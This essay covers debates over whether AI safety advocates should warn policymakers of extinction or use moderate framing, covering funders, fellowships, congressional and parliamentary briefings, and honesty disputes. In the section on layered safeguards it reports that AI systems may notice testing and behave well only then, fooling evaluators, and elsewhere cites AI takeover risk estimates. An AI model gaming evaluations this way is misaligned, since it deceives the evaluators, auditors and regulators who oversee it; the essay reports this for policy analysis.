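# The case for moderate AI risk messaging to policymakers

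## Who argues for moderate messaging, and what they propose

Many people who work on AI safety policy, in think tanks, charities, companies and legislative offices, believe advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth. They have long disagreed about whether to tell officials so. Some favour moderate framing, which presents AI risk through national security, misuse, evaluations or transparency without leading with extinction. Others want to give officials an extinction warning, a plain statement that advanced AI could kill everyone. People on both sides often have similar forecasts and disagree more about tactics than about the risk itself.

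Much of the debate over messaging concerns the Overton window, the range of ideas that an audience takes seriously at a given time. The term is named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. The window varies by audience, so a defence committee's staff and machine-learning researchers have different ones. People who follow an insider strategy work within the existing window. They seek influence by becoming trusted and useful sources for officials, using cautious language and making achievable requests. People who follow an outsider strategy try to move the window through public statements, campaigns and briefings that bluntly state their full concern. Many people do some of both.

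### Washington in 2023

The dispute became urgent in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

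Officials took a sudden interest in AI. By September 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was hosting closed meetings with technology executives and researchers, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. At least one Republican senator was receptive to warnings about existential risk. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, quotes Mitt Romney as saying that testimony on the subject underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

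### The network and its money

Politico wrote about Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since 2025), a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many of them see AI as one of the main threats to human survival.

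In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fully funded fellowship that would place people interested in AI or biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for initial terms of six or twelve months. Fellows in Congress could expect to brief members, draft legislation and build coalitions. The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became its first cohort. By October 2023, Politico found, the money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The arrangement was legal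 because a 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay for such staff.

Think tanks received larger sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, the research institute that has advised the American military since the 1940s, got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specialises in defence policy, received several grants, including one for its researcher Paul Scharre's work.

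The critics Politico quoted objected to the focus on existential danger and to financial ties with AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the cataclysmic scenarios "speculative science fiction". Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a licensing regime might entrench both companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a clear conflict of interest in letting the fellows help with AI bills.

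Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that rules on the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. The denial about screening is only partly convincing, because Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it expected no particular worldview. Politico did not, however, trace a clause of any bill to a Horizon fellow. Its clearest example of a specific request was a licensing proposal by Jeff Alstott of RAND. He said he had shared it with about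 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he had asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

The episode is awkward for advocates of moderation because Politico accused the network of putting "AI apocalypse" at the top of Washington's agenda, even though much of the network spoke in moderate terms. The 2021 call for fellows was about the "long-term societal impacts" of emerging technologies and did not use the word "extinction". CSET told Politico that some of its researchers stressed AI's present harms. A House committee described its fellow's work in terms of innovation and American competitiveness. The network was still labeled this way because reporters could trace the grants to a funder whose views on catastrophe were public. Lazzaro (2023) even criticized the network's quietness, describing the operation in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*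 as an attempt to sway officials "quietly from the inside".

The attacks continued after the change of government. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported. By about that time Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Moderation may well have helped its advocates gain access, but it did not keep them from being called doomers.

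### What the funder's staff say

Open Philanthropy's caution about policy predates the debate over messaging and doesn't depend on how policymakers react to talk of extinction. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, describes the main difficulty as "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether a policy, once achieved, would do good or harm. Tighter American regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might push development towards countries with lower safety standards. For example, suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of damage, leaving a 40% chance of doing nothing, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit. A funder in that position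 will tend to prefer research and training to campaigns for particular laws.

The funder's position was much the same four years later. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its work on AI governance and policy, wrote in November 2024 that most of its spending in the field had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge, because it was so unclear which risks were worst, when they might arrive and what would help. His teams spent "almost no time directly advocating for specific policy ideas". They funded many people who develop and debate such ideas, often disagree, and sometimes lobby for nearly opposite policies.

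In the same statement, he wrote that the leading AI companies "are creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. He was not a moderate about the danger, and he wanted substantial regulation. He also noted that most people in the field were left of centre, and he called work that reaches conservative audiences especially urgent.

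The closest thing to a staff view on messaging came from his colleague Trevor Levin, in a December 2023 comment with an "extra-heavy" disclaimer that he spoke only for himself. Levin mainly advised people to choose their advocacy by comparative advantage, so that those with years in Congress would meet staffers and good writers would write. He thought this mattered most where there was a high risk that a bad early impression would make officials distrust an idea and others who hold it. He was "very, very nervous about getting short-term victories by making bad arguments", and observed that even Congress had begun to complain about the rigour of AI safety research. He also wanted the issue to stay bipartisan and advocates to avoid needlessly antagonising AI bias researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers.

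Levin still saw value in the outsiders. He thought the Future of Life Institute and a quieter think tank, The Future Society, had complemented each other in the European Union, because the institute's pause letter started a public conversation that gave officials the context for more productive talks with the think tank. He also thought well of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. He was unsure about PauseAI, whose activists campaign for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. He thought raising awareness of catastrophe was "really good", but that demanding a pause might backfire with the experts policymakers defer to, and he worried that activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. In 2024 he made a fuller argument for small policy wins.

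### From talent to persuasion

The funder has since moved some way towards the work it used to leave to others. Its AI governance team directed over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job notice that also sought a coalition-building expert and a strategist with experience of issue campaigns. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, a notice with a January 2026 deadline, advertised for someone to fund polling, spokesperson training, media work and advertising. The stated reason was that both decision-makers and the general public need to understand advanced AI much better. The funder still worries that such efforts might backfire, and it required candidates to be able to anticipate how.

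Coefficient Giving's public tone has also changed. In a 2026 announcement, it warned that transformative AI "may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it". In May it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026), which Rosenfeld, a senior member of staff, first wrote to explain his fears to family and friends.

The money also comes from more sources. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) in 2025, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Good Ventures, which had been reluctant to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, said in October 2025 that it would consider funding a wider range of such work, case by case.

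None of this means adopting the outsider strategy. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over American AI policy from Muehlhauser. Watney's background was far from doomsday advocacy, as he had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that exists to speed up scientific and industrial progress.

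### Three moderate frames

In practice, advocates of moderate framing make the same few requests, which an official can grant without sharing their fears.

Advocates who frame AI risk as a national security issue usually ask for export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. People worried about AI catastrophe want to restrain a competitor that, in their view, has few guardrails on its research, while China hawks want to deny chips to a rival army. The two groups can back the same bill, as the Washington Examiner describes them doing. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips, and legislators added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had a part in it. A drawback of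 this framing is that an official who accepts controls as a way to beat China may conclude that the United States should also build AI faster.

**Evaluations** are tests of what an AI model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has led its policy work, asked for outside bodies that can run them. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) wrote that he had so far advocated "no regret" actions, including building up third-party measurement. These are steps that are useful whether powerful AI comes soon or late. An official can agree because testing yields information and bans nothing, and because the capacity to test will be useful in either 2030 or 2040. Clark acknowledged that these steps would almost certainly not be sufficient if powerful systems arrived by 2026 or 2027.

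**Transparency** proposals would have developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, as in the laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York. In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. It also costs developers little, and a legislator who thinks the fears are overblown can support it as a way to find out. But Amodei admits that safety advocates also asked for transparency, chip controls and economic data because these "felt like all that was possible". He now considers them too little, and wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous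 models.

### No party line

The evidence is mixed on whether Horizon fellows are more worried about AI in private than in public. Some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The safety advocate Mikhail Samin has complained that Horizon people are not "x-risk-pilled", meaning convinced that AI threatens human existence, though he added that some readers had met a minority who were. If he is roughly right, many of the fellows speak moderately because they hold moderate views.

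Other insiders speak openly of extinction. In September 2023, Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate panel about long-term dangers, and testimony from Alstott, among others, frightened Romney. Clark (2026) complained in *Import AI 458* that commercial and geopolitical rivalries were drowning out the "existential-to-the-species" side of AI. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may become a threat to humanity itself, perhaps soon, and may then call for harsher measures than he proposes, but for now, he adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

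## The argument that extinction talk costs credibility, and the replies

Trevor Levin set out much of the theory behind the insider strategy in April 2024, in a short post on his page *tlevin's Quick takes*. He thought people in AI safety policy relied too heavily on the metaphor of the Overton window. The metaphor makes it easy to assume that a bold proposal will either widen the range of acceptable ideas or leave it unchanged, and Levin asked when anyone had last "tried to open a window and accidentally closed it instead". He thought a bold proposal could also narrow the range.

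### Poisoned wells and ratchets

Levin argues that officials, such as congressional staffers, don't have time to study every proposal, so they go by whether the people behind it seem credible and whether other experts agree with them. A proposal that sounds unreasonable can "poison the well" because officials may remember it and distrust allies of the group behind it, even when those allies propose something milder.

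His example was a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of an AI takeover, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters". Sometimes the airstrike proposal seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable by comparison, but often people took it as proof that "doomers" want crazy things.

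As far as Levin could tell, the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. His example was the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects more than $10 billion a year in subsidies. Advocates count on a ratchet effect, in which a small policy gain is hard to reverse and makes the next one easier. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Levin valued this requirement partly because it gave an office the legal authority to collect the information and staff who would learn to use it. A later government could have expanded this system instead of creating one, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

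A commenter with long experience in Washington disagreed, arguing that Congress now passes few bills and those tend to be very large, so an ambitious request may suit it better than a small one. But the same commenter noted that lawmakers attach many small proposals to the large bills Congress has to pass each year. The chip-export measure described above got into the Senate's defence bill this way. This way of legislating seems to me to help Levin's case as much as it hurts it.

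Levin was arguing against radical requests, not extinction warnings. He thought the 2023 extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and the writings on rogue AI by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, were all great. He put these in a "highly distinct category" from demands that particular people take drastic action. An advocate could accept everything in his post and still tell a senator that AI might kill everyone, as long as she then asked for something modest.

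Levin admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence either way. Tyler Johnston, who broadly agreed with him, pointed to some evidence for the other side. Research on anchoring shows that a high opening figure pulls later judgements towards it, and a bold request might do the same. Some lawmakers may privately worry about AI but keep quiet until someone else speaks. Johnston also mentioned studies of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals change support for its moderates. Levin found this "all pretty compelling".

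### False alarms

An extinction warning could also damage credibility by coming too early. After the many warnings in 2023, some people in the field worried about what would happen if dangerous systems were still decades away. In that case, by 2028 the public might have seen useful products and some real harms, but nothing close to extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would look silly, and it would be harder to persuade them to act again just as the real danger began.

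People with this worry wanted the warnings to continue, but they wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knows the date and that it could be more than a decade off. They also advised against quarrelling with researchers who study AI's present harms, because in five years those researchers might look like the ones who were right.

One reply was that AI would keep improving, so hardly anyone would later laugh at the extinction warnings of 2023. Progress since then has supported this. But years of impressive products without a disaster can make a technology seem harmless, and people who use AI every day may be less willing to hear that it could kill them.

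### Layers of protection

Many insiders think of their small wins as layers of protection, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Testing, incident reporting, audits and liability rules each miss some dangers, but a disaster would have to get past all of them.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the layers fail independently. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten worse safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, leave a one in ten billion chance if their failures are independent. If all ten fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

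Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. They left out evaluations and government controls, so their result applies to policy only by analogy, and an audit rule and a liability rule may fail for different reasons. However, much of the moderate agenda relies on tests. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models from human feedback, has warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that behaves well only during tests could fool the evaluator, and through the evaluator's results, the auditor and the regulator.

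### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose an ideal policy, such as licensing for the most powerful models, would add 100 units of safety. One group asks for it outright and has a 2% chance of success, so the expected value of its request is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units.

Another group asks for two small steps. The first has a 50% chance of passing and is worth 2 units. If it passes, the second also has a 50% chance and is worth 4 units. If both pass, there is a 10% chance that the government later expands them into the ideal policy. The expected value is:

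(0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.25 × 0.1 × 100) = 4.5 units

Someone who had to choose would take the small steps, but only because of the 10% chance of expansion. Without that chance, the small steps would be worth 2 units, the same as the bold request.

In practice, different groups can try both routes. The table adds up the results and leaves out the small chance that both lead to the ideal policy.

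| Scenario | Chance of each small step | Value of small steps | Value of bold request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps only | 50% | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Both, with no credibility cost | 50% | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Both, with a mild cost to allies | 40% | 3.04 | 2 | 5.04 |
| Both, with a severe cost to allies | 30% | 1.86 | 2 | 3.86 |

The bold request is worth making even if it harms allies somewhat, but it becomes a mistake once it pushes the chance of each small step below about 36%. If it instead made the moderates look more reasonable and raised their chances to 60%, the total would be 8.24 units. Whether a movement should want its radicals to speak up therefore depends on the size of the credibility loss, and neither Levin nor his critics had a measurement of it.

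If there is only time for the first small step, the moderates' plan is worth 1 unit, so the bold request is the better choice.

### If there are only three years

Levin accepted this last point. If powerful AI was about three years away and nobody had time to build on small wins, he wrote, it would be "better to take a 2% shot" at a policy that might work. If it was five years away, he still preferred to make small gains in 2024 and 2026 and be better placed by 2029.

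In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and that neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them. He put the risk over the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

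Christiano is an insider who had been head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and had just joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also called on the labs, as a private citizen, to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

If Christiano is right about the timing, Levin's argument is much weaker than it was in 2024. The worry about false alarms is weaker too, because there may be no later campaign to save credibility for. But a short deadline doesn't make Congress any more likely to grant a bold request. And a sound warning can still come to look like a false one. If the risk of takeover over the next year is 10%, as Christiano estimates, there is a 90% chance of no takeover, and if none happens, some officials will probably decide that he was wrong.

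### Radical or just incompetent?

Akash, who had met many policymakers, commented under Levin's post and disagreed with him about what damages advocates' credibility. Akash blamed advocates who are uninformed or rude, waste people's time, don't understand how government works or have no specific request. When Akash asked policymakers about annoying meetings, they never complained that an idea was too radical.

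Levin replied that the two problems go together. The stranger an idea is, the better an advocate has to explain it, and radical requests tend to need more complicated procedures. An amendment to an existing export-control law is a fairly simple request, whereas a new agency to license AI training would be unfamiliar and very hard to set up.

Akash also noted that opponents of regulation have a strong incentive to call almost any rule extreme. Levin thought one could say that about any policy dispute. Still, the attacks on Open Philanthropy's network support Akash's point, since critics called its members doomers even when the members spoke in moderate terms.

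### Is it lying?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, made the moral objection earlier, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They said that too many people in AI safety wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, but thought this infeasible and publicly asked for less. They said that hiding a belief is lying if it "predictably leads people to believe false things".

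They also complained that when they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. This poses a problem for Levin's theory. If officials look for signs of consensus, experts who keep quiet about their fears make those fears look less common than they are, so anyone else who voices them loses more credibility.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable and to pause if the safeguards fall behind. They thought many supporters of these policies privately wanted AI development to stop altogether, and that "the loudest silence" came from Christiano.

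Christiano replied under the post that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, but he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. Three years later he called for a pause, which is consistent with that reply.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was friendly with many of the people the post attacked, called it misleading because he thought it confused a pause in training larger models with a halt to all progress, including progress in chips and algorithms. Many people doubted that pausing only the training of larger models would help much, because developers could catch up quickly once the pause ended. Greenblatt thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator enforced them, and someone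 who believes that isn't hiding a wish to stop everything. He did agree that organisations, especially AI companies, should state their views on the risk clearly.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think a general pause would be good government policy. He compared this to climate change. He thought scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. Like Levin, he was much more comfortable with blunt warnings than with radical requests.

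The most useful reply came from Eli Tyre, who had interviewed several people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about an AI takeover. He didn't call this lying, because they believed the bioweapons danger was real and people in politics leave out much of what they believe. He thought it would be a lie to give a falsely low estimate of takeover risk when asked directly.

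Tyre believed that poisoning the well does happen. In his example, newcomers pitch a licensing scheme to congressional staffers and show that they don't know how Congress works. Six months later, a more experienced group brings a similar plan and finds that the staffers already think the idea is foolish. The newcomers' mistake is ignorance, as Akash would say, but it still harms their allies, as Levin would say.

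Tyre worried about the pressure this fear put on everyone else. Established advocates wanted newcomers to be careful, and he suspected that this made people hide their more extreme beliefs. The Overton window won't move if everyone stays within it. He wanted groups with different beliefs to say different things, though he admitted that people working in Washington knew far more than he did about how officials would react.

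Alfour has since argued, in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), that the fear was groundless. He wrote that most lawmakers have never heard of the risk, and that once someone tells them, they naturally care about staying alive. One reader replied that this may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that a law that stops companies from making a lot of money takes real persuasion.

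### A senator's question

The people arguing under Leahy and Alfour's post could test their standards on a real case, the testimony of Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. He appeared before a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the letter calling for a pause. His written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), was typical of moderate framing, and at the hearing he spoke freely about the use of AI to make pathogens more dangerous.

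At the end of the hearing, the chairman, Gary Peters, brought up the "apocalyptic, scary stories" about AGI and asked each witness what risks it posed, how likely it was in the near future and how fast the technology was moving (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, official transcript). One witness left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues. Another, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, said that AGI didn't keep him up at night. Matheny answered, "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question." He then recommended outside testing and controls on computing hardware, which he said would be important whether AGI came sooner or later than expected.

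Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, thought the answer gave a poor picture of what Matheny believed, though he wasn't sure whether to call it a lie. Arthur Conmy replied that the question was about timing, and that Matheny had expressed honest uncertainty about it. Ben Pace thought Peters had clearly asked about apocalyptic risk and that Matheny had avoided the subject, which Pace considered hiding rather than lying. Hubinger was somewhat disappointed by the answer, but thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

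The transcript partly supports both Conmy and Pace, because Peters asked about the risks as well as the timing. Matheny's answer covered only the timing. Whether it was dishonest depends on what he privately believed, and his critics were guessing at that.

Matheny still missed an opportunity. Peters had raised the subject himself and had just said that AI was moving too fast for Congress to wait and see what went wrong. Matheny had worked on the White House National Security Council and in senior intelligence posts, so few witnesses had more credibility to risk. He could have said that he didn't know the odds but took the danger seriously, if that was his view, and then made the same modest recommendations.

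### Can anyone steer the window?

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026) doubts that either side can predict the effects of its words. To plan a shift in opinion, an advocate has to forecast how allies, opponents and journalists will react, and then how they will react to one another. Manheim thinks such forecasting is mostly guesswork. People remember the few campaigns that seemed to work and forget the many that achieved nothing.

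His main example is "Defund the Police", a slogan that American activists took up in 2020, hoping that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look sensible. Instead, Republicans attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and the moderate reforms suffered by association. This is very close to what Levin means by poisoning the well.

But Manheim criticizes strategic silence just as strongly. He writes that many effective altruists spent years speaking cautiously about AI risk to build credibility, and then public interest surged for reasons unrelated to their plan. Their caution had left them less ready to speak plainly when people finally wanted to listen. He grants that some of the credibility they built probably helped. Still, nobody can disprove a claim that the time isn't right yet, so it is easy to mistake fear for prudence. He advises usually saying what you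 think is true.

If Manheim is right, nobody can estimate the loss of credibility in the worked example with much confidence. But he accepts that careful sequencing can work when the audience is well defined and the speaker quickly learns how it reacted, and he is unsure how far his advice applies to legislative negotiations. A lobbyist who leaves extinction out of a meeting about chip exports may therefore be making a sound choice. It is much harder to defend a whole movement keeping quiet for years because it expects the public to be more receptive later.

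## What people report from meetings with officials

Nobody has measured how much credibility advocates lose by talking about extinction, but many advocates have described their meetings with officials. These accounts are the most direct evidence on whether officials will listen, though they call for some caution because most of the advocates recommended the approach they had used themselves.

The stories that support caution are weak evidence. Levin heard people hold "bombing datacenters" against the whole field, but he didn't say who they were or whether anyone had lost a meeting over it. Tyre's example of a botched licensing pitch shows how such harm could happen but not how often it does. Failures probably go under-reported, though, because an advocate who alienates a congressional office may never find out, and one who does find out has little reason to publish the story.

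### Congressional staff in 2023

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the roughly 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. He had little policy experience and got many of the meetings by cold email. He had first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

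Most of the staffers Akash met were eager for someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is. Some were already worried about extinction, which he had wondered whether they would dismiss as science fiction. But their worry rarely led to action. Many were glad that someone else was thinking about the problem and didn't expect their own member of Congress to take it up. About one office in ten was considering playing a serious part in legislation. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill.

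These meetings only partly tested a blunt approach. Akash told staffers he worked on "global security risks from advanced AI", and he cited the extinction statement once it came out. He listed loss of control among other dangers but seldom made it his main point. He later thought he should have emphasised it more.

Akash also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them that a meeting wasted an hour. He put more weight on actions that took staffers some effort, such as sending him drafts or introducing him to colleagues and, in two cases, to members of Congress. One commenter, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, was still sceptical. He argued that the least powerful offices are the easiest to get into, and that their staff are there to make as many people as possible feel heard. He thought the real negotiation happened around committee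 chairs, whom Akash hadn't mentioned. Akash agreed that committees were extremely important, especially for passing a particular bill.

Some 20 to 40 policymakers, all from outside the AI safety world, never complained to Akash about radical ideas. Their closest complaint was about groups that get upset about delays because they don't understand why their idea can't happen quickly, for example because it needs a committee's approval and someone else's money. But people asked a general question about annoying meetings will think of the visitors they see most often, and few of those predict human extinction.

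### A dinner and a book

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI systems might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and spoke of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) wiping out humanity, starting perhaps in as little as three years.

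The guests guessed wrong about what the official was ready to hear. But this was one official, whom Soares doesn't name, and people have suggested to him that such officials may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

His evidence from the book is better because he says how many people he asked. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. Advocates use moderate framing partly to reach people like these, yet most of this small group publicly praised a book whose title warns of extinction. But an endorsement doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and elected officials were much warier. Most declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public. Johnston had suspected this of some lawmakers.

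A commenter thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, which was a large part of why he proposed the book. He also credited people who had spent years making blunt arguments to Congress. Reports from meetings can't show how much those arguments contributed to the shift, because AI was improving the whole time.

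### ControlAI in Britain

The largest body of evidence for speaking bluntly comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its staff email lawmakers they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to support a public statement. Alfour came up with the plan.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes ControlAI's British campaign, which she leads. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% the House of Lords and 22% the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The MPs and staffers who first saw the campaign's statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians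 later signed it. The first ten were the hardest to win over, and after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

In a comparison of British campaigns, lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the other signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, put the total across all countries at 279 lawmakers by March 2026, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. The group's work in Canada also led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

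The British statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The signatories then ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. They were signing an extinction warning quoted from other people and a request that the government had already accepted in principle. Levin, who liked the 2023 extinction statement and worried about radical requests, could have approved of this combination. The statement doesn't mention banning superintelligence, though García Martínez writes that later conversations turned to a ban, and some MPs have since called for one.

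A commenter under Alfour's essay on the "Spectre" doubted that the signatures meant much. By the commenter's count, only 35 of the campaign's 112 supporters at the time were MPs. The commenter looked up what five of these MPs had said about AI and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or statements about deepfakes, sexualised images or the climate effects of data centres. The campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords, but by the commenter's estimate the Lords debate five to ten issues every working day.

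Alfour replied that he had wanted to show that experts were wrong to call extinction too far outside the Overton window for politicians, not to report on ControlAI's impact. The signatures support him on that. But he had also criticised people who work on safety tests or more gradual policies for not doing what ControlAI does, and to justify that criticism he would need to show that his supporters go on to act.

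lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The table uses their figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns, with the monthly rate worked out from them.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters a month | Staff working on lawmakers |
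|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | about 3 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7.3 | about 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 3.7 | about 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | about 10–20 |

ControlAI's rate looks less impressive if one counts only MPs. It gained about 46, or roughly three a month, while the People's Pledge gained seven a month. But the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI started with no contacts and was warning about a danger few politicians had heard of, so its pace is still good.

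The Big Ask is the harder comparison, because it led to a law. It only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is easy for them to do, but about 200,000 members of the public also wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch. After 16 months, ControlAI had its two debates and an amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI systems that the Commons had yet to consider.

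### The few people who decide

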